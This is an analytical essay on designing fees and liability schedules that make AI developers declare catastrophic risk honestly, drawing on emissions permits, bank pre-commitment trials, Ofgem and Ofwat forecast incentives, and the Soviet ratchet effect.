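Improper rules often look sensible, even to specialists. Gneiting and Raftery show that the score Wilson, Burrows and Lanzinger proposed in 1999 for weather forecasts is improper. Meteorologists also use skill scores, which compare a forecaster with a reference forecast such as the historical average. These are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, because adjusting for the reference forecast changes what the forecaster gains from each answer.

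A regulator could make a similar mistake by refunding part of the fee. Suppose it uses the logarithmic schedule but refunds half the fee after any year without a catastrophe. This makes higher declarations cheaper but leaves the liability unchanged, so the best declaration becomes 2p/(1 + p). A developer that believes the risk is 1% declares 1.98%. Crediting the fee against the liability after a catastrophe distorts the declaration much less. The best declaration is then p/(1 − p), or 1.01%, because the developer rarely gets the credit.

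### Polluters who report their own costs

Environmental economists also arrived at the idea of balancing two opposed incentives, in their case by studying firms that misstate what it costs them to cut emissions. Before the United States began trading sulphur dioxide permits, the Environmental Protection Agency surveyed polluters about these costs. According to *Tell the Truth or Not?* (Requate, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues, 2019), the firms overstated them, and the agency therefore set the emissions cap much too high.

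Firms that expect free permits exaggerate the cost of cutting emissions to get more of them, while firms that expect a charge for each tonne understate it so that the regulator will think a low charge is enough. The economist Evan Kwerel argued in 1977 that a regulator planning to use only a charge learns nothing useful by asking firms about their costs. *Emissions Charge and Asymmetric Information* (Bulckaen, 1997) quotes a passage in which Kwerel writes that a firm would always have done at least as well by reporting lower costs.

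In Kwerel's solution, the regulator issues a fixed number of tradable pollution licences and pays firms a subsidy for each licence they hold but do not use. It calculates both the number of licences and the subsidy from the costs that firms report.

An example with invented figures shows how the two balance. Suppose that when firms emit X tonnes in total, cleaning up one more tonne costs 100 − X dollars and prevents X dollars of damage. The best total is 50 tonnes, where both figures are $50. If the firms report honestly, the regulator issues 50 licences, sets the subsidy at $50, and licences trade at $50.

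If the firms understate their costs as 80 − X, the regulator issues only 40 licences and sets the subsidy at $40. But the last tonne cut to bring emissions down to 40 tonnes really costs $60, so firms bid the licence price up to $60. If they exaggerate their costs as 120 − X, the regulator issues 60 licences and sets the subsidy at $60. Licences are then plentiful, but nobody will sell one for less than $60 because the regulator pays that much for each unused licence. Either lie raises the price from $50 to $60, which is worse for firms that have to buy licences.

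Dasgupta and colleagues pointed out that this works only if each firm expects the others to be truthful. Suppose the other firms have understated their costs so heavily that the total would be 80 − X even if the last firm were honest, giving a price of $60. By exaggerating its own costs, the last firm can bring the total closer to 100 − X and the price closer to $50, so honesty is no longer its best choice. They did not think this made Kwerel's idea too weak, but they preferred a scheme like their own tax, in which honesty is best whatever the others do, which economists call a dominant strategy. They also noted that Kwerel's licence market needs many competing firms, and that if some firms' emissions did more harm than others', each firm would face its own licence price and a black market would probably follow.

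Caffera and Dubra (2006), in *Getting Polluters to Tell the Truth*, add that honesty is only one of potentially many equilibria in Kwerel's scheme. If all firms earn more in an equilibrium where they all exaggerate, they will probably end up in that one. Caffera and Dubra also observe that no regulator uses either scheme, and attribute this partly to complexity. Their alternative requires inspectors to have at least a small chance of detecting a false cost report. That is a reasonable assumption for a paper mill, whose processes the Environmental Protection Agency has described step by step, but not for a developer's beliefs.

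Tarn's scheme avoids the problem that Dasgupta and colleagues found, because Tarn's fee and liability depend only on its own declaration, whether or not its competitors lie. The regulator could easily lose this advantage, for example by setting the fee rate from the industry's average declaration. Each developer would then have an extra reason to declare a lower probability, because with only a handful of large developers, each would noticeably affect the average. To keep honesty a dominant strategy, the regulator has to fix the fee and liability schedules before it sees any declarations and keep them unchanged for the year.

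Opposed incentives may also limit a lie without removing it. Bulckaen shows that if a firm must cut its emissions to the level its reported costs imply, it will understate those costs only until the extra cleaning costs more than the lower charge saves. The understatement is small if damage grows almost in proportion to emissions. Similarly, under the inverse-proportional liability, each developer's declaration differed from the truth by a predictable amount.

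Firms will report exactly honestly only if the payments are calibrated exactly. Montero (2008), in *A Simple Auction Mechanism for the Optimal Allocation of the Commons*, achieves this by selling licences at a price equal to the damage done by the last tonne and then refunding part of the money. The derivation closely resembles that of the liability schedule. Montero writes down what a firm would pay after any report, requires the true report to be the cheapest, and solves for the refund.

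If the regulator refunds nothing, a single firm with the same cost and damage figures as before does best to claim that its costs are about 67 − X. If the regulator refunds everything, which amounts to free licences, the firm claims 200 − X and gets enough licences to avoid cleaning up at all. If the regulator refunds half, the firm reports 100 − X. It pays $2,500 for 50 licences and gets $1,250 back, leaving a net payment of $1,250, which equals the total damage from its emissions.

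Requate and colleagues tested the three versions on 623 students at a Malaysian university. Each student played a firm that privately knew its level of unregulated emissions and reported a level to a regulator. As the theory predicts, students overstated their emissions when licences were free and understated them when they had to pay the full price. With Montero's refund, they almost always told the truth. Under full payment, the understatement was small once an industry had two or three firms, because no single firm could then change the price much.

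This is good evidence that people learn to answer honestly when a payment rule makes the honest answer cheapest, even if nobody explains the mathematics. But the students learned by playing and knew their emissions exactly, whereas an AI developer gets no practice rounds and can only estimate its risk.

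## What does a developer declare if extra liability starts above the declared amount?

When a developer declares an amount of harm, D, instead of a probability, the simplest fee is tD, paid at the start of the year. If its models then cause harm H greater than D, the developer owes m × (H − D) on top of the compensation it would owe anyway.

Suppose the fee rate t is 1% and the multiplier m is 10. Declaring one more dollar costs the developer one cent and saves it $10 if the year's harm exceeds the declaration. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving $10 is worth one cent, so the developer raises its declaration until it believes the year's harm has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding the declared amount.

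In algebra, the developer's expected cost is tD + m × E[max(H − D, 0)], where E stands for the expected value. The slope of this cost is t − m × P(H > D), where P(H > D) is the chance that harm exceeds the declaration. The cost is lowest where the slope is zero:

P(H > D) = t/m

The chance that harm exceeds D falls as D rises, so the cost falls up to this point and rises after it. With these rates, the developer declares the 99.9% quantile of its possible harm, which is the amount it believes harm has a 99.9% chance of not exceeding. The regulator picks the quantile by setting t/m, again without knowing what the developer believes.

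A quantile can be very far from the expected loss. In the earlier example, Tarn's staff estimated a 1.5% chance of $1 billion in harm and a 0.5% chance of $10 billion, which gives an expected loss of $65 million. The table shows Tarn's expected cost at three fee rates with a multiplier of 10, excluding ordinary compensation, which is the same in every row.

| Declared amount | Expected cost at 1% fee | Expected cost at 10% fee | Expected cost at 25% fee |
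|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $650 million | $650 million | $650 million |
| $65 million | $638 million | $644 million | $653 million |
| $1 billion | $460 million | $550 million | $700 million |
| $5 billion | $300 million | $750 million | $1,500 million |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $1,000 million | $2,500 million |

Tarn's beliefs stay the same, but it declares $10 billion at the lowest fee rate, $1 billion at the middle one and nothing at the highest. No fee rate makes $65 million the single cheapest declaration. Each of Tarn's declarations minimizes what it expects to pay, but a regulator that treated any of them as Tarn's expected harm would be badly wrong.

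A developer would declare its average harm under a different payment rule. The declaration would have to reduce what the developer owes on every dollar of harm, from the first, and the fee would have to grow with the square of the declaration. Suppose each $1 million declared takes 0.2 cents off the liability per dollar of harm, and the fee is $1,000 times the square of the number of millions declared. Tarn then does best by declaring its average, $65 million. It pays a fee of $4.2 million and expects to save $8.5 million in liability. But the average doesn't show how far harm could exceed it, which is what a safety regulator most needs to know. A developer that did exactly $65 million of damage every year would declare the same amount as Tarn.

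Asking for two quantiles is probably more useful. Tarn would declare $1 billion under a ratio t/m of 1% and $10 billion under a ratio of 0.1%, with a separate fee and charge for each. The regulator would learn from the gap between the two amounts that Tarn's rarer accidents are much larger.

### Catastrophes that developers declare as zero

Suppose a developer believes there is a 0.05% chance that its models will cause a $100 billion catastrophe, and otherwise expects no harm. If it declares $100 billion, it pays a $1 billion fee. If it declares $50 billion, its expected cost is $750 million. If it declares zero, it pays no fee and its expected cost is $500 million, which is 0.05% of a $1 trillion charge. So it declares zero. This is an honest declaration under the scheme, because the 99.9% quantile of its harm is zero.

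The size of the catastrophe makes no difference, because the fee and the expected charge grow in proportion to it. Zero remains the cheapest declaration whether the damage would be $1 billion or $10 trillion. A developer that put the chance at 0.15% would declare the full $100 billion, since its expected charge would be $1.5 billion if it declared zero. For a catastrophe of a single size, the declaration shows only whether the developer puts the chance above or below t/m.

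The scheme can rank developers in the wrong order. A developer that sees a 0.5% chance of $1 billion in harm declares $1 billion and pays $10 million, while one that sees a 0.05% chance of $1 trillion in harm declares zero and pays nothing, although its expected harm is a hundred times as large.

The regulator can lower t/m so that developers declare rarer catastrophes too. Raising the multiplier to 100 would achieve this, but the charge for an undeclared $100 billion catastrophe would then be $10 trillion, which no company could pay. With a multiplier of 10, cutting the fee rate to 0.1% gives the same ratio. The developer with the 0.05% risk would then pay $100 million to avoid an expected charge of $500 million, so it would declare the full amount. But exaggerating would also become cheaper. Declaring $200 billion instead of $100 billion would cost an extra $100 million, down from $1 billion.

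Some risks will fall below any ratio the regulator sets. A scheme based on probabilities also has a lowest permitted declaration, but a developer whose risk is below that minimum still pays the fee for it and owes a large liability if the event happens. Under a scheme based on declared amounts, a developer whose product could cause a rare catastrophe pays nothing in advance, and the regulator cannot tell that developer from one whose products are harmless.

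### A multiplier on the whole harm

A legislature might find it simpler to say that a developer owes ordinary compensation if harm stays within its declaration and m times the whole harm if it does not. Consider a single possible harm of size h and probability p. If the developer declares h, its expected cost is th + ph. If it declares zero, its expected cost is pmh. Any number in between adds to the fee and saves nothing, because the harm would still exceed the declaration. The developer therefore declares h only if

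p > t/(m − 1)

and otherwise declares zero. With a fee of 1% and a multiplier of 10 the dividing line is about 0.11%, hardly different from the 0.1% under a charge on the excess.

The two rules differ much more when the amount of harm can vary. Suppose an incident would be equally likely to do any amount of damage up to $10 billion. The table gives the cheapest declaration under each rule, again with a 1% fee and a multiplier of 10.

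| Believed chance of an incident | Declaration if the charge is on the excess | Declaration if the multiplier applies to the whole harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Zero | Zero |
| 0.15% | $3.3 billion | Zero |
| 0.2% | $5 billion | Zero |
| 0.25% | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 0.5% | $8 billion | $10 billion |
| 1% | $9 billion | $10 billion |

If the extra liability is a charge on the excess, the declaration rises steadily with the developer's estimate of the risk, but if it is a multiplier on the whole harm, the declaration jumps from zero to the maximum at an estimate of about 0.22%. The jump occurs because each additional billion declared adds the same $10 million in fees but protects the developer from the multiplier on larger harms than the previous billion did, so if the first billion is worth declaring, the rest are too.

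The cheapest declaration may fall somewhere in the middle if the developer has other beliefs. Where it falls then depends on how likely the developer thinks harms very close to that size are, not on how likely larger harms are, so the regulator cannot read the declaration as a quantile.

Applying the multiplier to the whole harm would also put huge sums at stake in small disputes over the size of the harm. A developer that declared $5 billion would owe $5 billion for a harm of that size and $51 billion for a harm of $5.1 billion. It could save $46 billion by getting the damage estimate lowered by 2%. Under a charge on the excess, the same reduction would save it $1.1 billion, including the reduction in compensation.

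### Banks that declared their own losses

American bank regulators once considered a nearly identical rule. Large commercial banks held 1.3% of their assets in actively traded financial instruments in 1979 and 13.2% in 1994, according to the Chicago Fed's *Bank Capital for Market Risk* (1996). A sudden fall in prices could wipe out a bank's capital, the shareholders' money that protects depositors. Regulators wanted banks to hold enough capital to cover such losses, but each bank knew its own trading far better than the regulators did.

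The international answer was to let banks use their own statistical models. Each bank would calculate a loss it was 99% confident it wouldn't exceed over ten days, and the regulator would require at least three times that amount in capital. The Chicago Fed saw that a bank could exploit this by keeping one model for running its business and another for producing low numbers.

The Federal Reserve Board's *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995) asked for comments on a pre-commitment approach. A bank would state the largest trading loss it expected over the next period, perhaps three or six months, and hold that much capital. If it lost more, it would face a penalty, such as a fine, a higher capital requirement or limits on its trading. The Board's analysis suggested that the penalty should grow with the amount by which the loss exceeded the commitment, as a charge on the excess would.

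The bank pays no fee for its declaration, but capital is expensive to hold, which discourages high declarations just as a fee would. In Kobayakawa's *Designing Incentive-Compatible Regulation in Banking* (1998), if another dollar of capital costs η and the fine is ρ for each dollar of excess loss, the bank commits the amount that its losses will exceed with probability η/ρ. This is the t/m result with η in place of t and ρ in place of m. For example, if a dollar of capital costs two cents for the period and the fine is $2 per dollar of excess loss, the bank commits the 99th percentile of its losses.

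An AI regulator would have one advantage over a bank regulator, because it would set t itself, whereas a bank regulator doesn't set η. If every developer pays the same cash fee, every developer declares the same quantile. With banks, a second bank whose capital cost four cents would commit an amount that it expected its losses to exceed 2% of the time. Its commitment would not mean the same thing as the first bank's, and the regulator would not know by how much they differed. However, a bank's commitment is itself a fund that can absorb the loss, while a developer's fee is gone by the time the harm occurs.

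Banks can also limit a loss once it has begun. The Federal Reserve Board expected them to sell positions as losses mounted, and it wanted the length of the period to reflect how quickly the regulator could monitor losses and force such sales. A developer may be able to withdraw a model that is doing damage, but it cannot sell its exposure to a catastrophe that is already under way.

Kobayakawa found the same ranking problem that arises with very rare AI catastrophes. A bank with more variable returns is riskier, but at some penalty rates it may commit less capital than a safer bank because it is less likely to exceed a particular level of loss. The ranking is reliable if the riskier bank is more likely to exceed every level of loss. Otherwise it depends on the penalty rate. He suggested offering banks a menu that pairs each capital level with its own penalty rate, but showed that in some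 cases the menu would rank banks correctly only if penalty rates were above a certain level.

### The penalty as a put option

Paul Kupiec and James O'Brien, the two Federal Reserve economists who devised the approach, analysed the penalty as a put option in *The Pre-Commitment Approach* (1997). A put option gives its holder the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, called the strike price, and pays off when the asset is worth less than that. They showed that a bank facing a fine on excess losses has in effect given its regulator put options on the bank's trading portfolio. The bank chooses the strike price when it makes its declaration.

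Suppose a bank holds $100 million of risky securities and commits $10 million, so the strike price is $90 million. If the securities end the period worth $84 million, the bank has lost $6 million more than it committed, and at a penalty rate of 2 it owes $12 million. If it had committed $15 million, the strike price would have been $85 million and it would have owed $2 million. This kind of option is more valuable to its holder, and so more costly to the bank, when the portfolio is riskier or the commitment is smaller. A developer's charge on excess harm works like the opposite contract, a call option, which pays off when a value rises above the strike price. Here that value is the amount of harm, and the strike price is D.

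Kupiec and O'Brien asked whether the fines would stop banks from gambling at the expense of government deposit insurance. At the time, the US insurer charged premiums that did not fully reflect a bank's risk. A bank could buy risky securities, keep the profit if they rose and leave the insurer to repay depositors if they collapsed.

The answer depended on what else the bank had to lose. In the simplest version of Kupiec and O'Brien's model, where banks can raise capital at no cost and buy securities of unlimited risk, the approach can work only for banks that have profitable loans to make. A bank without such loans either takes no risk, so the fine never applies, or risks everything, so the fine adds nothing to what it could already lose. Likewise, a developer with a profitable, fairly safe business should respond more to a charge than a developer that has staked its whole business on a single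 model.

They then simulated more realistic cases, in which raising capital is expensive, using twelve banks that differed only in the loans open to them. Without any capital rules, deposit insurance was worth 69 to these banks in the model's units. A penalty of one dollar for each dollar of excess loss cut this to 21, a penalty of two dollars to 11 and a penalty of three dollars to 10. The value of the banks' shares fell by less than 4% under the one-dollar penalty, partly because some of them gave up gambling and made profitable loans instead.

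So most of the benefit came from a modest penalty. But a few banks kept gambling at every rate Kupiec and O'Brien tried. The fines were least effective on banks whose best loans used only a small part of their insured deposits, leaving plenty of money for risky securities. Some banks could also escape the fines by moving the same risk from trading into lending, which the scheme did not cover. An AI scheme that defined harm narrowly would similarly encourage developers to shift risk into harms it did not cover.

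Kupiec and O'Brien concluded that penalty rates would work best if the regulator tailored them to each bank, but that this was impractical because the regulator would need to know each bank about as well as its managers did. As a compromise, they suggested lower rates for banks with more capital relative to their debts, since those banks had less reason to gamble.

### Ten banks try it out

The New York Clearing House, an association of large banks, ran a trial from October 1996 to September 1997. Eight American banks, one Swiss bank and one Japanese bank took part, including Citicorp, Chase Manhattan and J.P. Morgan. Considine (1998) reports in *Pilot Exercise* that each bank told its regulator before every quarter how much capital it was committing, and afterwards how much its trading had made or lost. No bank paid a fine, and the banks assumed that the penalty would be public disclosure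 if a bank's losses exceeded its commitment.

American Banker's *Precommitment System For Market-Risk Capital Said to Succeed* describes how the banks chose their numbers. Each bank started with statistical forecasts for the quarter, asked experienced traders whether the forecasts made sense, and then took them to its chairman. Jill Considine, the president of the Clearing House, told the newspaper that the banks had been conservative because they did not want competitors or regulators to learn that they had used up their capital.

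No bank exceeded its commitment in any quarter. The banks took this as support for the approach and asked regulators to adopt it in place of the existing rules. Their commitments had generally been well below what the internal-models rule would have required, which they said was because that rule was too cautious.

The trial could not support so strong a conclusion. Parkinson (1998), a Federal Reserve official, points out in *Commentary* that none of the ten banks made a loss in any of the four quarters. A bank that had committed nothing would therefore have passed. In Considine's figures, quarterly profits range from 42% of the bank's commitment to 6.6 times the commitment. The results counted brokerage fees and dealers' margins as well as gains on the banks' own bets, so a bank with steady income from customers could lose a lot on its bets and still report a profit.

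Even in worse markets, a year would have been too short. Ten banks over four quarters give 40 results. If every bank had honestly committed its 99% quantile and the results were independent, the chance of seeing no breach would still have been 67%. If every bank had committed too little, so that each had a 5% chance of a breach every quarter, the chance of seeing none would have been 13%. With AI the wait would be far longer. If ten developers each honestly declared the harm it would exceed once in a thousand years, the regulator could expect one breach a century.

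The choice of penalty also made the commitments hard to interpret. The quantile a bank declares depends on the penalty for exceeding it. Here the penalty was embarrassment, which nobody had measured and which probably differed from bank to bank. Embarrassment also may not grow in proportion to the excess. If it is the same for a small breach as for a large one, the penalty jumps at the declared amount, as it does with a multiplier on the whole harm. So although the ten banks took the exercise seriously, their commitments can't be used to test whether the formula η/ρ describes what banks do.

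### Why regulators did not adopt it

When the trial began, American Banker's *Big banks test setting own market risk capital levels* reported that pre-commitment might become the industry standard after the test. By 1998 pre-commitment had stalled. Parkinson said the Federal Reserve was still studying it but the Basel Committee, which coordinates bank regulation across countries, was not actively considering it. Most regulators seemed to think the internal-models rule would work well, and some openly doubted that pre-commitment could.

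The regulators' existing rule was hard to replace. *Risk-Based Capital*, a 1998 report by the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, notes that American law required capital rules based on risk weights and that the United States had agreed to coordinate any changes with the other members of the Basel Committee. None of the American regulators the office interviewed expected to adopt a new approach alone, or expected major changes to the international rules soon.

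Regulators also doubted that they would enforce the penalty when it mattered. Banks complained to the Federal Reserve that a fine "hits the bank when it is down", in the Chicago Fed's phrase. The Federal Reserve Board wanted banks to be reasonably certain of the penalty, but it also wanted the right to suspend penalties during extreme market turmoil. It asked whether the prospect of a waiver would weaken the incentive. A waiver would weaken it, because a bank that expects one half the time will commit as if the fine were half as large. A government that relied on a developer's models might be just as reluctant to make that developer pay ten times the excess harm.

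Economists raised further objections to the penalty. In *The Pre-Commitment Approach in a Model of Regulatory Banking Capital*, Prescott (1997) worked out the best possible fines for his own model and found the proposed ones inefficient and potentially very high by comparison. In *Deposit Insurance, Bank Incentives, and the Design of Regulatory Policy*, Kupiec and O'Brien (1998) acknowledged that regulators would have to know each bank's cost of raising capital and its investment opportunities to set the best policy. In *Assessing the Pre‐Commitment Approach to Bank Capital Regulation*, Dowd (2002) concluded that the approach works only for banks with unlimited capital, which do not need it because they cannot fail.

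The objection about the cost of capital largely disappears if an AI regulator charges a uniform cash fee. Dowd's objection is stronger here, because with a multiplier of 10, a tenth as much harm is enough to exhaust a company's assets. If Tarn had only $2.5 billion to lose, at a 1% fee it would declare $1 billion rather than $10 billion, since the larger accident would ruin it whatever it had declared.

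Parkinson favoured a compromise that does not depend on fines, adapted from an idea by the economists Daripa and Varotto, who feared that bank managers would not act in their shareholders' interests. A bank could commit less capital than the standard rule required, perhaps down to some minimum. If its losses then exceeded the commitment, it would return to the standard rule for an extended period, with a higher multiplier than before. An AI regulator could similarly let developers declare their own figures and impose an official estimate on any developer whose harm exceeded its declaration. The threat would matter to a company that had survived a moderate accident, and the regulator would need an official estimate ready to impose.

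## Do organisations declare honestly when honesty pays only slightly more?

A truthful scheme makes the honest declaration the cheapest, but a slightly dishonest one costs almost the same. Suppose Tarn believes its risk is 1% and faces the logarithmic schedule, with a fee of $100 million per percentage point. Its expected cost is $561 million if it declares 1%. Declaring 0.9% adds only about $0.5 million, and declaring 0.8% adds $2.3 million.

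Tarn's penalty for declaring 0.9% instead of 1% is small. If it buys its liability relief in coupons, the lower declaration means going without those that cost between 0.9 and 1 cent per dollar of relief. Tarn values that relief at 1 cent per dollar, so it loses at most a tenth of a cent per dollar by going without it.

For small errors, the extra cost is about −L′(p) × (q − p)²/2, so an error half as large costs a quarter as much. Every smooth truthful schedule has this property, because the honest declaration lies at the bottom of the cost curve, where the slope is zero. The regulator can make the curve steeper by multiplying the fee and the liability by ten, but Tarn would then owe $460 billion after a catastrophe instead of $46 billion, and declaring 0.9% would still cost it only about $5 million more than an honest declaration would.

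### Cost forecasts from British energy networks

Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, has tried a scheme of this kind on companies with billions of pounds at stake. It limits what the owners of power lines and gas pipes can charge, because their customers can't switch to another network. To set the limit, it needs to know what running each network will cost. The companies know more about that than Ofgem does, and they gain if Ofgem's figure is too high.

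Ofgem used an Information Quality Incentive in RIIO-1, the price controls that began in 2013 and 2015. Each company forecast its costs, and Ofgem compared the forecast with its own estimate. A company with a lower forecast relative to that estimate received a larger fixed payment and kept a larger share of any savings, but it also bore a larger share of any overspending.

Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), a workshop presentation, includes the matrix for the transmission networks, which carry energy over long distances. The table shows part of that matrix. All figures are relative to Ofgem's estimate, which is set at 100. In each row, the company whose forecast was correct receives the highest reward.

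| Actual spending | Reward after forecasting 100 | After forecasting 110 | After forecasting 120 | After forecasting 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.50 | 2.38 | 2.00 | 1.38 |
| 110 | −2.50 | −2.38 | −2.50 | −2.88 |
| 120 | −7.50 | −7.13 | −7.00 | −7.13 |

A company that forecast 100 and spent 100 saved nothing and collected a fixed payment of 2.50. If it forecast 110 instead, Ofgem gave that forecast a weight of one quarter and allowed the company 102.5. By spending 100, it saved 2.5 and kept about 48% of that, or 1.19. It also collected a fixed payment of 1.19, for a total of 2.38.

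Forecasting 10% too much cost the company 0.12, or roughly an eighth of 1% of its spending. Forecasting 20% too much cost it 0.50, which is about four times as much and matches the formula for small errors. By contrast, a company that forecast 100 and then cut its spending to 90 earned an extra 5.00.

Ofwat, which regulates water companies in England and Wales, used similar menus in its 2009 and 2014 price reviews. Oxera's *Menu regulation* describes a version in which a company that spent 95 earned 1.56 if it had planned to spend 95, 1.31 if it had planned 105 and 1.50 if it had planned 90.

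Such small differences matter only if a forecast has no other effect. If a company that will spend 100 forecasts 110, and this persuades Ofgem to raise its own estimate by a quarter of 1%, the company earns slightly more than it would have by being honest. Ofgem knew of this danger, and one aim of the reforms it discussed in 2018 was to make the mechanism less sensitive to the companies' influence.

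By then, Ofgem could compare the original forecasts with what the companies expected to have spent by the end of RIIO-1. Gas distribution companies had forecast 22% too much, electricity transmission companies 20%, electricity distribution companies 10% and the gas transmission company 3%. Under the transmission matrix, overestimating by 20 points cost a company only about 0.5% of its spending.

Ofgem acknowledged that some of the gap could be due to real efficiency gains. The consultancy CEPA's *Review of the RIIO Framework and RIIO-1 Performance* (2018) examined why most networks were spending less than Ofgem had allowed them. It attributes part of the underspending to efficiency and other parts to luck and generous allowances. For example, labour and materials cost less than expected, and some transmission projects did not go ahead because nobody built the power stations they were meant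 to connect.

The forecasts were too high, but nobody can say how much of the excess was deliberate. Electricity and gas transmission companies faced the same matrix, but their forecasts were 20% and 3% too high respectively, so the matrix alone can't explain the difference.

One comparison suggests that larger rewards might have helped. Ofgem accepted the best business plans early, which it called fast-tracking. In electricity distribution, the fast-tracked companies received extra upfront revenue of 2.5%, about twenty times what a company lost by forecasting 10% too much under the transmission matrix. Their forecasts were 1% too high, compared with 14% for the other distribution companies. But Ofgem had chosen them because their plans looked good, so they may have been more accurate anyway. In electricity transmission, the fast-tracked companies still forecast 14% too much.

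### What the regulators chose instead

Ofgem considered strengthening the incentive. Under its enhanced matrix, a company that forecast 110 and spent 100 would have lost 0.5 instead of 0.12. This required varying the companies' share of savings much more, from 80% for a forecast of 70 to 20% for a forecast of 130. A company that honestly forecast high costs would then have had little reason to reduce them.

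Ofgem eventually decided to abolish the mechanism because, it said, the incentive had failed to prevent excessive forecasts (Utility Week, 2019). The charity Citizens Advice supported the decision, as did energy researchers at the University of Exeter, who had accused electricity distributors of gaming the system. SP Energy Networks, one of the regulated companies, thought the mechanism was flawed but better than the alternative.

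The replacement, called the Business Plan Incentive, rewards companies for good plans and for forecasting costs below Ofgem's benchmark. Ofgem's *RIIO 3 SSMD Overview* (2024) lists it under "Truth Telling and Efficiency Incentives", but it does not make honest forecasts the most profitable, because a company gains from forecasting low costs whether or not it expects to achieve them.

Oxera's *BPI incentives at the RIIO-GD3 DD* (2025) criticises Ofgem's new mechanism because an over-optimistic company pays no extra penalty later. The old mechanism made a company with a low forecast bear a larger share of any overspending, but the new one sets the same share for every gas distributor. In the terms of a risk declaration, Ofgem kept the fee and dropped the matching liability. Northern Gas Networks, which stood to lose money from Ofgem's assessment, paid for the report, but its description of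 the incentives is correct.

Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025) keeps the method unchanged for gas and transmission networks from April 2026 to March 2031. The results range from a £16.8 million penalty for SGN to a £26.1 million reward for Cadent, both gas distributors. The eight companies' rewards and penalties total about £78 million, compared with £28.7 billion of approved spending, so the incentive is still small.

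The reward also depends heavily on Ofgem's benchmark. In its draft decision, Ofgem awarded Northern Gas Networks an extra 0.373 percentage points of return on equity for its comparatively low costs. After Ofgem received new cost information and corrected an error in its model, the reward became a penalty of 0.004 points.

Ofgem will require electricity distribution companies to justify all their proposed spending from 2028 against engineering evidence and benchmarks. Their plans are due in December 2026, according to Electrical Review's *Ofgem tightens ED3 rules as DNOs prepare grid investment plans*. An AI regulator would find it hard to do the same. Ofgem can compare eight gas distribution networks and decades of bills for similar pipes, but there are no past AI catastrophes from which to build a benchmark.

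Ofwat also moved from rewarding accurate plans to rewarding ambitious ones. In its 2019 price review, a company that planned to spend 10% less than Ofwat's estimate kept 60% of any saving and bore 50% of any overspending. A company that planned to spend 10% more kept 40% and bore 60%. In the table of outcomes that Ofgem reproduced, a company does at least as well with the lowest plan as with any other, whatever it ends up spending. A company would hesitate to file the lowest plan only if it feared that Ofwat would use it to cut the company's allowance, a problem Ofgem raised when it considered copying the scheme.

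For its 2024 review, Ofwat graded water companies' business plans on quality and ambition, and at first rated Southern Water's plan inadequate. In 2025 the Cunliffe review recommended abolishing the grades. Frontier Economics' *Removing Ofwat's Quality and Ambition Assessment (QAA)* (2025) argues that the grades gave companies a reason to tell Ofwat what they thought it wanted to hear. Frontier Economics still wants a redesigned incentive to replace them, because Ofwat's successor will also know less than the companies do.

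### Soviet factories and the ratchet effect

Soviet planners had the same difficulty with factories. A manager who admitted that his factory could produce more got a higher target, which made his bonus harder to earn. In 1971 the Soviet Union began introducing a bonus scheme meant to make managers more candid. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed it in *The new Soviet incentive model* in 1976.

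The planners set a tentative target and a bonus for meeting it. The factory could then choose a different target, and its planned bonus rose by β for each extra unit it promised. At the end of the year, it received α for each unit above the target it chose and lost γ for each unit below. The scheme works if α is less than β and β is less than γ, so that a unit earns more if the factory promised it, but promising a unit and failing to produce it costs more than the promise earned. Official guidance put α at least 30% below β and γ at least 30% above it.

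Suppose the tentative target is 1,000 tonnes with a bonus of 5,000 roubles, and α, β and γ are 7, 10 and 13 roubles a tonne. A factory that knows it will produce 1,100 tonnes gets 6,000 roubles if it promises 1,100, and 5,700 if it promises either 1,000 or 1,200.

Here each tonne of misstatement costs the factory 3 roubles, starting with the first. If the factory knows it will produce 1,100 tonnes, promising 1,090 costs it 30 roubles. But if it thinks that any output between 1,000 and 1,200 tonnes is equally likely, promising 1,090 instead of 1,100 costs it an average of only 1.5 roubles. Uncertainty therefore weakens the incentive to avoid small misstatements, and a developer declaring its possible harm is very uncertain.

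Weitzman showed that a factory uncertain of its output chooses a target that it expects to meet with probability (γ − β)/(γ − α), which is 50% in this example. The target is therefore a quantile of the factory's forecast, just as a developer charged for harm above its declaration declares a quantile of the harm it forecasts.

The scheme dealt with a single year, but factories also had to think about later ones. Planners tended to base new targets on recent results, so a factory that did well could expect a harder target next time, which economists call the ratchet effect. If the factory in the example hides its extra capacity, promising and producing 1,000 tonnes, it gives up 1,000 roubles that year. Suppose it instead reveals the capacity in the last year of a five-year plan, and the planners raise the tentative target to 1,100 tonnes for the same bonus. It earns the extra 1,000 roubles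 that year but loses 1,000 roubles in every year of the next plan, a total of 5,000.

Weitzman acknowledged that the reform did not remove this problem, though he thought it made the problem much less severe because the planners meant to fix the terms for five years. He also noted reports that some factories had trouble understanding the procedure and that planners weren't sure how strictly to apply it. In university lecture slides, Grigoriadis blames the ratchet effect for the scheme's failure in practice.

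Later theory is also discouraging. Laffont and Tirole (1988) studied a regulator that learns from a firm's behaviour and cannot commit to ignoring what it learns. They found that firms with different costs are very likely to behave alike, which is called pooling, so the regulator cannot tell them apart.

The ratchet can benefit the public, at least once companies have revealed their costs. CEPA describes price control as a repeated game in which customers benefit when Ofgem uses the costs revealed in one period to set lower allowances for the next. But a company that expects this has a reason to reveal less.

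### When a risk declaration has other uses

A regulator that collects risk declarations would want to act on them, perhaps by delaying the release of a model declared high-risk or demanding more safeguards the following year. If the declarations became public, customers and investors would react too. These responses would give the developer reasons to understate its risk, and the scheme penalises small understatements only slightly.

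Public alarm would probably grow with the number declared. Suppose each percentage point that Tarn declares costs it $50 million in lost business, on top of the $100 million fee. For Tarn this is the same as a fee of $150 million per point, but the liability schedule still matches a fee of $100 million. In algebra, if the side cost is b for each unit of declared probability, the cheapest declaration is

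q = pt/(t + b)

Here the declared risk is two-thirds of what the company believes, so Tarn would declare 1.33% if it believed the risk was 2%. A regulator that knew b could lower the fee to compensate, but b probably differs between a company that sells to hospitals and one that sells to game studios. Keeping declarations confidential would reduce b.

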